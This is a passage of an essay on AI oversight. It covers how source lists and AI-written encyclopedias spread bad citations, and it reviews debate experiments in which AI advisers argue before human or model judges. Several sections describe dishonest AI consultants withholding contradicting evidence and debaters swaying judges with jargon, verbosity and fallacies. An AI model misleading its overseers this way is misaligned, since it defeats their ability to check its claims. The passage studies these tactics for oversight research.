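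Sometimes a claim is cited to a source that copied it from the page citing it. In 2008 an American student jokingly added to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers picked up the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as evidence for it. A support check would pass that citation, because the newspaper did use the name. To catch the error, someone has to ask where the newspaper got the name, or notice that nobody used it before the Wikipedia edit.

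AI systems have added new links to this chain. Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, copied or lightly paraphrased much of its text from Wikipedia. *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that by January 2026 testers had found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 citing Grokipedia on subjects such as Iranian institutions and a British historian's life. A mistake on Wikipedia could therefore reach Grokipedia, then ChatGPT, and then a journalist who uses ChatGPT, and look better confirmed at each step. OpenAI responded, according to The Verge, that ChatGPT shows its sources so that users can judge their reliability, but this leaves users to decide which sources are admissible when they are the least likely to have time to do so.

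Official documents can also give a false claim a respectable source. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found that Grokipedia's article about her said her team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she says the figure was fabricated and that a witness had repeated it in written testimony to Congress, so the claim could be cited to a government record. The article also connected her team with Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which the testimony had not done. A support check would have caught the laptop claim, but it would have passed the tweet claim unless the rules recognised that testimony shows only what a witness said.

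Retractions undermine sources more slowly. A registry can flag a retracted paper, but not the later articles that relied on it. DiResta says that Grokipedia's treatment of vaccines and autism gives prominence to people with retracted papers. Institutions can also become less reliable. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its page on vaccines and autism to cast doubt on the well-established finding that vaccines do not cause autism. Wales told DiResta and colleagues that in the past nobody would have questioned the agency's chickenpox statistics, but that a politicised agency might stop collecting good data. Rating an institution separately for different periods, as was done for CNET, would let a procedure keep using its older material.

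The stored copy of a source may also be false. Wikipedia's editors link to archived copies because web pages disappear, and by early 2026 the English edition had almost 690,000 links to archive.today. According to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), the site had used its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. Editors then found that its operator had altered some saved pages, replacing the operator's own alias with the blog owner's name. They decided to remove the links, although some sources survive nowhere else. Software that checks quotations against such an archive would mark altered words as verified. A procedure should save its own copy of every source at the start of a dispute, and compare copies from two unrelated archives if the original is gone.

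### Sites built for AI systems to repeat

AI models have made it easier to fake a convincing news outlet. Wales recalls a site that announced Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. Editors looked through the site and found only four pages. That quick test is much less useful now that an AI model can fill a site with thousands of articles. Wales thinks English speakers would still spot a fake English newspaper, but admits that he would struggle with one from Thailand. Wikipedia editors working in one language may also reject a source that editors in another still cite. In 2022, European Union analysts found that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions cited pro-Russian disinformation sites that the English edition had blacklisted.

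Estimates of how much such sites influence chatbots differ widely. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that only about 5% of chatbot answers to the questions they posed contained disinformation. They concluded that chatbots cited the network mainly on topics that better sources had barely covered. If so, a judge should be most suspicious of a quotation when the only sources on a subject are new, obscure or unrated. An opponent is also least likely to find anything to quote in reply on such subjects.

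Some evidence suggests that language models do not reliably recognise poor sources. In 2024 Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models real web pages that disagreed about contested questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, then changed features of the pages to see which changes affected the models' answers. A page's relevance to the question had a large effect, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find persuasive, had little. This makes a model harder to fool with a scholarly style, but anyone can make a page relevant by repeating the question and answering it directly, and a relevant page may still be false. The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a procedure should apply its admissibility rules before the model reads a page, rather than rely on the model to discount a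 bad source afterwards.

### What happens when the pool changes

Wikipedia and Grokipedia allow a rough comparison of two pools of sources, because they cover many of the same subjects under different rules. Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared their citations, and DiResta reports the results. About 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, were to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or deprecated. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 100 citations of LifeSiteNews, which campaigns against vaccines, 42 of the white nationalist forum Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars.

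The gap was widest on controversial topics, where 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages cited at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. For blacklisted sources, the figures were nearly 22% and 2.0%.

These figures use Wikipedia's own ratings, so a critic of those ratings can't use the figures to judge which encyclopedia is more accurate. They also count a page if it has even one bad citation, which penalises pages with many references. Still, the difference in blacklisted sources is too large to explain that way, and few critics of Wikipedia would defend Stormfront. The 53% also means that Wikipedia's list works more by strongly discouraging sources than by blocking them.

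A separate comparison by Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri relies on more than those ratings. Yasseri writes in *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* that many Grokipedia articles closely resemble their Wikipedia counterparts, but a substantial group differ in style, sourcing and political leaning. Rhododendrites also noticed that Grokipedia relies much more on primary sources, such as government documents and posts on X. Rhododendrites based this partly on a table that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced when asked how it ranks sources. A reader fairly objected that chatbots are unreliable when describing how they work.

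The two encyclopedias also differ in how people can challenge a source. On Wikipedia, anyone can object on an article's discussion page and appeal to other editors. On Grokipedia, people submit suggestions through a form, and the model marks each one as approved or rejected in a public log (Lawfare, 2026). DiResta used the form to report the errors about her, and the model corrected them about two weeks later, after comparing her complaint with the source. So the process can work, but the same company runs the encyclopedia, the model that writes it and the model that reviews complaints. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Columbia Journalism Review that Grokipedia looks like a "centrally controlled knowledge production system". The Chenab Times (2026) reports that by 31 October 2025, four days after Grokipedia's launch, Wikipedia's editors had begun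 using software to warn about or log new links to it.

A narrow pool can still produce a correct answer. DiResta spent a few hours testing the AI search tool on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. It cited almost only conservative outlets, such as Fox News and The Epoch Times. But when she asked whether the 2020 election had been stolen, it answered no, because the Fox articles it cited acknowledged that it had not been. One informal test proves little, but it shows how strictly checking that sources support an answer can limit the damage from a slanted pool, as long as some source in the pool has reported the fact.

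### Who should set the list

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales and left after about a year, is the best-known critic of the source list. In *Nine Theses*, he argues that Wikipedia has adopted the outlook of a Western ruling class that is "globalist", academic, secular and progressive, and he thinks the list builds that outlook into Wikipedia. He objects that an anonymous editor proposed the list, that it excludes mostly disfavoured media, and that editors treat it as strict policy although nobody formally adopted it as policy. He also objects that banning an outlet excludes the true and important things it publishes. Sanger wants editors to be free to cite such sources again and to tell readers how different groups regard them.

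This is part of a larger argument about neutrality. Early Wikipedia policy, which Sanger helped to write, told editors to represent every side of a dispute fairly and not to imply that any side was right. The present policy gives views space in proportion to their support in reliable sources. Sanger thinks this settles every dispute in advance in favor of the side that dominates universities and the mainstream press. He would allow competing articles, each written from a stated viewpoint, and would have an elected assembly make policy. He would also require the most powerful editors to use their real names. By his count, only 14.5% of them do now.

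DiResta and Wales think the rules already contain the safeguard. DiResta argues that Wikipedia's editors write their rules down, argue in public and let anyone take part who brings good citations. Someone who thinks editors misjudged an outlet can read the old discussion and start a new one. Wales adds that refusing to judge sources would be intellectually irresponsible, since a social media influencer is not as good a source on medicine as the New England Journal of Medicine. He accepts that the list falls more heavily on the right and attributes this to the growth of low-quality right-wing outlets. He suggests that wealthy conservatives should fund better ones.

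DiResta and Wales both see a danger in powerful people who want to change the rules from outside. DiResta reports that Republican members of Congress demanded the names of volunteer arbitrators, who rule on editors' conduct. Ed Martin, then the acting US attorney in Washington, sent Wikipedia a letter hinting that its non-profit status could be at risk. Wales says that governments elsewhere have arrested editors, so Sanger's demand for real names could put people at risk. When Turkey blocked Wikipedia, the foundation refused to hide a page and won in court after about three years.

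Much of the disagreement is about why the list leans against right-wing outlets. A fair process would exclude more of them if they make more uncorrected errors, but the same lean would be evidence of bias if editors forgive errors in outlets they like. Neither side offers a measurement that separates these explanations. Rhododendrites suggests a third, that people try to cite unreliable right-wing sources more often, so editors discuss them more. A useful test would have people from across the political spectrum check a random sample of each outlet's stories without seeing the outlet's name, then compare the error rates with the list's grades.

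Openness alone can't settle which sources should count either. A public rule protects people only if someone who disagrees with the editors is still willing to argue, which can take two months and 67,000 words. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found that as Wikipedia's editors took firmer positions on sources, those more sympathetic to fringe views became discontented and many left. Wikipedia became better at rejecting pseudoscience, but the group that rates its sources became less varied. Wales says that outsiders also find the discussion pages very hard to interpret.

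For AI oversight, the case for public, written rules is stronger than the case for any particular list of sources. The company that built the AI system should not control the list, because it would gain from admitting sources that favour its model. Sanger's idea of competing viewpoints could help if it were modified so that the judge decides the same claim under two or three published lists, maintained by different groups. If the verdict is the same under every list, the choice of list doesn't matter for that claim. If the verdict changes, the judge can publish the disagreement and name the source responsible, which is more informative than a single confident verdict.

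## Debates in which the judge sees only verified quotations

Once a source is admitted, the two sides can argue from it. Researchers have studied this stage mostly through debates about a short story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The story is the only source, so nobody argues about admissibility, and software confirms every quotation. The experiments can therefore measure how well someone judges from a few confirmed passages, and how much it helps if an opposing debater chooses some of them.

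### The hidden-story protocol

Michael and colleagues took their stories and questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The stories are out-of-copyright science fiction, about 27,700 characters long on average. They kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. They also dropped any question that a reader could answer from one or two sentences of the story, since a debater could win the debate with a single quotation. The judge in each debate saw two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

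In this set-up, which researchers call information asymmetry, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. This stands in for the knowledge gap between an expert AI system and its supervisor. The judges started with almost no idea of the answer, giving each side a 45% to 55% chance of being right in 91% of debates.

A debate ran as follows.

1. The judge read the question and gave a probability for each answer.
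2. Each debater, assigned one answer at random, wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge replied with questions or comments and updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see.
4. The judge either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round, in which debater A wrote first and debater B second.

Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted these quotations in yellow so that the judge knew they were word for word. The judge saw the two speeches only when both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay might have revealed which debater was dishonest.

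At the end, the judge received a score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A perfect score is 0. If a judge continues twice and ends with 90% on the correct answer, the score is log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25. If the judge had put that 90% on the wrong answer, p would be 0.1 and the score about −3.42. A confident mistake lowers the score far more than a few extra rounds do, so judges do best by reporting what they believe. Another round improves the score if it raises the probability on the right answer from 80% to 83%.

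The penalty exists because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story, and the judge would no longer depend on the debaters. Debaters had no such penalty. Each scored the logarithm of the probability the judge gave their answer, so a losing debater had no reason to end the debate quickly. In consultancy, the single adviser got the two debaters' combined allowance of 1,500 characters a turn, with up to 500 of quotation.

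### Results with human and AI debaters

Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty.

Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. They revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancy. For a story of average length, 3.5% is about 970 characters, or one long paragraph.

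Consultants quoted more in each round than the two debaters combined, yet their judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, even without a supporting quotation, while a consultant, who has no opponent, has to prove everything. If so, debate would lose part of its advantage under a strict source-grounded procedure, where judges give unquoted claims no credit even if they go unrefuted. Debaters would probably have to quote more of the text.

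The scores are less impressive than the accuracy. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by giving each answer 50% at the start. Judges in every condition were overconfident when they reported 90% or more, which the scoring rule penalizes heavily. The comparison is also weakened because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, with a somewhat different mix of participants. They ran partial checks for the effects of these differences.

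When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did not improve accuracy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Because dishonest GPT-4 consultants rarely fooled judges even without an opponent to rebut them, the experiment can't show much about the value of adding one.

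In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clear gain with AI debaters by making them more persuasive. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that had not read the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds. Consultants could write 300 words a turn and debaters 150 each, to keep the comparison fair.

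| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Khan and colleagues measured the 60% for people on a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only a rough baseline. The human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters.

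Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. But judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, which is the danger already described in training on human ratings. However, both experiments used models trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues did not know whether debate would work as well with deceptive models.

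### How much the quotations matter

Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a quotation tool. A debater put tags around the words it wanted to quote, and software searched the story for them. The software then changed the tags to mark the quotation as verified if it found an exact match, or unverified if it didn't. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quote-verification tool contributed by running debates and consultancies in three versions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The advocates could only quote in the first, only argue in the second, and do both in the third. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, since the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, well above the combined version, so the advocates' own prose helped the wrong side on balance. Khan and colleagues still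 used the combined version for their main experiments because people find it more natural to read.

Research on people who check AI answers fits this result. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for fact-checking. People trusted the assistant more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence than when it added its own verdict, explanation and confidence, which led them to rely on it too much. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes people checking an AI system's answers about a document. Compared with people who had only the document, those shown retrieved passages were less willing to accept the answers, and those shown explanations written by a model were more willing. Both aids saved time without reducing accuracy.

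Banning argument altogether would be a mistake, because some answers depend on the tone of a scene or on several events together. In Khan and colleagues' human experiment, 26% of the wrong debate verdicts involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A scientific dispute would raise the same problem, because someone has to explain why a confidence interval matters. A reasonable compromise is to show the judge the quotations first, followed by short comments from the advocates, each tied to a particular passage.

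Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes gave weight to quotations labelled as unverified, despite being instructed to ignore them. They revised the instructions to reduce the problem. It is safer to delete a failed quotation before the judge reads anything, as the procedure described earlier does. Deletion won't remove an invented passage that a debater paraphrases without quotation marks, so the judge also needs a rule that unquoted statements about the source don't count.

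Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they mostly relied on the quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### What a dishonest adviser leaves out

An exact quotation can still mislead the judge. For example, a captain in an invented story tells his crew that they are leaving a planet because of an engine fault, and later admits to a friend that he is running from the police. An adviser who defends "engine fault" can quote the announcement word for word. If the judge asks whether anything in the story contradicts it, the adviser says no. An honest adviser defending a true claim would also say no, so the judge learns very little from the reply. An opponent who has read the story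 can show the judge the contradiction by quoting the confession.

Both teams of researchers read the transcripts of the cases that judges got wrong and recorded the causes. One wrong verdict could have several.

| Cause, as a share of wrong verdicts | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
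| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side made poor use of the evidence | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent's points | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |

The percentages from Michael and colleagues correspond to only 25 consultancies and 24 debates that the judge got wrong, so 46% is 11 debates. Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong verdicts in all.

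Judges made fewer mistakes in debates, so these figures are easier to compare as shares of all sessions. Hidden evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 14% of all consultancies in the first experiment and 16% in the second. The adviser was dishonest in about half of all consultancies, so hidden evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in roughly three in ten consultancies with a dishonest adviser. Poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to a wrong verdict in about 7% of all debates in the first experiment and 8% in the second.

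The two failures need different remedies. A judge can do little about a passage that nobody reveals. An honest debater that picks a weak quotation, or repeats an old one when a better one is available, could improve with practice or with a more capable model. The dishonest debater would improve too, but Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the honest one gains more, at least on short stories. Their debaters could consider a whole story at once, so the results don't show whether the method would work when the evidence is a scientific literature, where an honest debater may never come across the decisive paper.

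Some of the judges' mistakes have simple remedies. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, which left the debaters no chance to respond. They suggest requiring one more round in both cases. A debate with a fixed number of rounds would avoid the first problem. More rounds do not always help model judges, though. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones became less accurate as debates went on.

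A judge may also see the contrary passage and rule against it anyway. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines AI judges that gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence although their instructions allowed a neutral one. In one test, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then ruled with that list available. In most of the one-sided rulings, the judge had already listed the evidence it overrode. The share was lower for the two open-weight judges, at 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. *Debating Truth* (2025), which applies debate to real-world claims, similarly reports that an untrained AI moderator could reach the wrong verdict even when both sides argued from gold-standard evidence.

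These findings are particularly concerning for the procedure described earlier, which relies on a third verdict, "not established", when sources conflict. The hidden-story experiments didn't test that verdict, because their judges had to choose between two answers, one of which was always right. If AI judges avoid the neutral verdict, an opponent could quote exactly the right passage and still lose. Requiring the judge to list the evidence is evidently too weak a safeguard. A stronger rule would bar the verdict "supported" until the judge had explained, for each contrary passage, why the claim still holds despite it. Researchers would need to test whether this rule changes verdicts or only leads judges to justify the same verdicts more persuasively.

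### When the judge can read the source

In most real disputes about published work, the judge could open the source. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with letting the judge do that. The study used nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges, three of them weaker than the debaters. In three of the sets, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and had no article, so nothing was hidden from the judge.

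When there was an article to quote, debate made every judge more accurate than answering unaided, except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which gained nothing. Every judge did best when it read the article directly. Without an article, debate helped little or not at all. One weaker judge improved slightly, another showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B did worse than it had alone. Debate beat consultancy on all types of question, but Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat because they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

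The experiments also covered cases where the AI system chooses which answer to defend. On questions with an article, it chose correctly 88% of the time. Judges were then more accurate overall with the system alone than with an opponent present, because the opponent talked them out of some right answers. When the system chose wrongly, judges did much better with an opponent. Overall accuracy could matter more for everyday use, but oversight is meant to catch a capable system when it is wrong, so there the opponent's help in those cases matters more. Adding an opponent is still likely to make judges reject some true claims.

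These results suggest that much of debate's success with hidden stories came from finding the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes this point about the earlier experiments, noting that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the text. Finding passages is still valuable because a supervisor can't read every trial of a drug, even if they could read a whole 20-page story.

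In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much source text a judge needs. They asked AI judges to find errors in text written by other models, with and without the source material the text was supposed to respect. On one benchmark, they scored three judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, so 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

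Judges who saw only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims still found 98% of the errors that a judge found with the full text. That is encouraging for debates that reveal only a few per cent of a story, but Kumar and colleagues selected the text for relevance, whereas debaters choose quotations to win. A neutral search tool could therefore do part of the opponent's job by showing the judge the most relevant passages before either side speaks. The opponent would still have to find passages that matter but don't resemble the claim, such as a correction in an appendix.

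Extra material can make judges less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues buried the right source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors that judges found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An advocate with a weak case might therefore try to flood the judge with loosely related sources. Limits on quotation length, like the 250 characters in the first experiment, protect against this and save time. Numbering the source's sentences and making the judge cite one for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

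### Debates with nothing hidden

Recent experiments have found that debate can also help when no text is hidden from the judge, but less dependably. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge a whole programming or logic problem, then had one model propose a solution and another agree or disagree with it. Hearing both models rather than only the proposer improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two pairings.

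The opponent helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two failed pairings neither condition held, and the judges summarised the objection as testimony instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. It suggests that a verified quotation helps by giving the judge something definite to check, much as a test case that makes a program fail does, and that a judge who merely notes an expert's disagreement gains very little from it.

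Elasky and colleagues also found that the opponent's first statement supplied almost all the benefit and that later rounds added nothing measurable. If that holds for disputes about sources, one well-chosen contrary quotation could provide most of the benefit of a full debate with a fraction of the effort. They did not test such disputes, however, and a claimant would need at least one reply to show that the opponent had quoted out of context.

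In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Neither side had a private text. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The starting figure was below chance because, by design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Consultancy did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

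So people can learn something from a debate without seeing verified quotations. The final 57.6% is far below the 84% and 88% from the hidden-story experiments, but the lack of quotations doesn't fully explain the gap. Carro and colleagues' judges had misconceptions to overcome, whereas people have none about a science-fiction story they don't know. Carro and colleagues deliberately avoided texts that only the debaters could read, because an AI system that surpasses its supervisors will differ from them in more than what it has read.

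### When "supported" and "true" mean the same thing

The hidden-story experiments can't show whether it is safer for judges to ask "Does the source support this?" than "Is this true?" The stories are fiction, so an answer is true only if the story supports it, and the two questions always have the same answer. This limit matters more for source-grounded adjudication than for debate research generally. Michael and colleagues observe that their judges were actually trying to work out which answer the question writer had in mind.

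A story is also a simpler source than most, because it is complete, nobody has retracted it, and no other source contradicts it. Using real articles doesn't remove this problem if researchers choose them because they contain the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues used very difficult science questions, each with an article that explained the answer, so, as with the stories, an answer the source supported was true. Researchers still use the hidden-story design, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses detective stories with known solutions and finds that rhetoric can sway judges even when both debaters must keep to the same facts.

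*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which covers claims about COVID-19, comes closest to a real dispute over sources. The debaters had a pool of both factual and misinformation sources, so the false version of a claim also had published support, and a judge who accepted any claim with a citation could have accepted both sides. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

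This shows that an opponent can help when bad sources are available, but it is not a test of source-grounded adjudication. The judges decided whether each claim was true, and no rule told them which sources to admit. The quotations were also unreliable, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to expand short search results into longer passages for the debaters to cite. A debater could quote a passage exactly and still use words that never appeared on the original page. With verified quotations and a ruling on each source, judges might have done better than 70%, or the rulings might have settled the outcome in advance.

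No published experiment appears to have changed only the judge's question, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could show the same debates, with the same verified quotations, to two randomly chosen groups of judges. One group would decide whether each claim is true, and the other whether the admitted sources support it. Some true claims would have to lack support and some false ones have it, or the experiment would repeat the flaw of the fictional stories. The researchers could then count how many false claims each group accepted and how many true ones it rejected.

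The group judging support should reject more true claims that lack a source and accept some false claims that a bad source supports. Any advantage should appear on false claims that sound convincing but have no real support, since a persuasive AI system would otherwise get those past a judge. Asking the narrower question would be worthwhile only if that advantage were large and lasted when the debaters knew which question the judge had to answer.

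## How rhetoric and prior belief still sway the judge

Checking quotations stops a debater from inventing evidence, but the debater still chooses how to present it, and the judge still starts with opinions. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that both presentation and prior opinions can sway the judge considerably, even when the two sides are tied to the same facts.

### The same facts, argued differently

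*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes the most direct test, which five researchers at Brown University ran with four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original puzzle had thought guilty. The instructions barred the debaters from using outside evidence or inventing facts. The judges had not read the story.

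Each side spoke three times, first to set out the facts, then to make its accusation and finally to reply. To create a manipulated debate, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and reply and left the rest alone. They used four treatments:

- **Anchoring:** the debater kept building its case around the facts it had presented first.
- **Verbosity:** the debater used far more words than it needed and added one more supporting reason.
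- **Jargon:** the debater used technical or legal-sounding language.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.

For each of the four stories, the researchers made one untreated debate and two versions of each of the four treatments for each side, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. They recruited 400 people online to judge one debate each, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. They kept 369 after removing those who failed a check or read implausibly fast.

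On average, a treatment moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 66.9% of debates when it used the treatment and 49.7% when its opponent did. Overall accuracy stayed at about 51% with or without treatment, because honest and dishonest debaters received the treatments equally often. Accuracy would fall if only dishonest debaters were willing to use them.

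The experiment can't show which treatment works because none of the estimated shifts was statistically significant alone. The shifts were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. The verbosity treatment also changed the content slightly by adding an extra reason.

The Brown researchers had also screened the debates before any person saw them. Six AI models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the treated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI model, and a casual attempt would probably have less effect. The result is still relevant to oversight, because an AI system that gains from winning would also discard the arguments that fail.

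Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so judges may have done better when the honest side went first because those stories were easier, although the researchers treat the gap as an effect of order. The honest side went first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a stolen necklace. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in those two stories, compared with 51% and 29% in the other two.

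The necklace story shows how a true fact can mislead. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a retired colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who reasoned mainly from physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, compared with 4 of 16 for the other judges, many of whom had decided that the colonel had somewhere to hide a necklace.

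Across all four stories, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who gave reasons. But much of that gap comes from the necklace story, and in the quarterback story these judges did slightly worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from the treatments. In manipulated debates, they sided with the treated debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave reasons.

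Warning judges about rhetoric may not help much either. Only 30% of judges in manipulated debates could say which side had the treatment. The judges who could tell chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Presumably they marked down honest debaters as well as dishonest ones for their style.

### Beliefs that survive a debate

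Judges may also start out wrong. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements in five experiments. Their debates about unfamiliar technology raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but that gain is based on only 92 of those judgements. Before the debate, the researchers asked each judge a general question, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then compared judges who had answered correctly with those who had not.

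| Judge's general belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken | 20.0% | 44.4% |

The mistaken judges improved more, but they still did worse than chance. With debate, 21% of all judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4% did the reverse. With a single adviser, 20% switched to the right answer and 22.5% to the wrong one. Judges with a single adviser became no more accurate overall, but their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

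The debaters had no sources to cite, and the researchers told judges not to look anything up. In a debate about 1970s American policy on supersonic passenger flights, one debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other, writing at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reliable source on Concorde would have settled the matter, but the judge had only the debaters' conflicting assertions. Mistaken beliefs would probably have less effect if judges could see such a source.

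The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* did have sources. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% for the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% for the sceptics. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group and rose from 59% to 64% among the sceptics. About half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued for a false one.

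These results are encouraging, but they are a weaker test of prior belief than they appear. The two groups began only two points apart, compared with 42 points in Carro and colleagues' debates, so a sceptical outlook had little bearing on how people answered these claims.

The comparison with the single adviser may also exaggerate debate's advantage, because the debates came second and the researchers invited back 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully the first time. These differences can't explain why accuracy rose during the debates.

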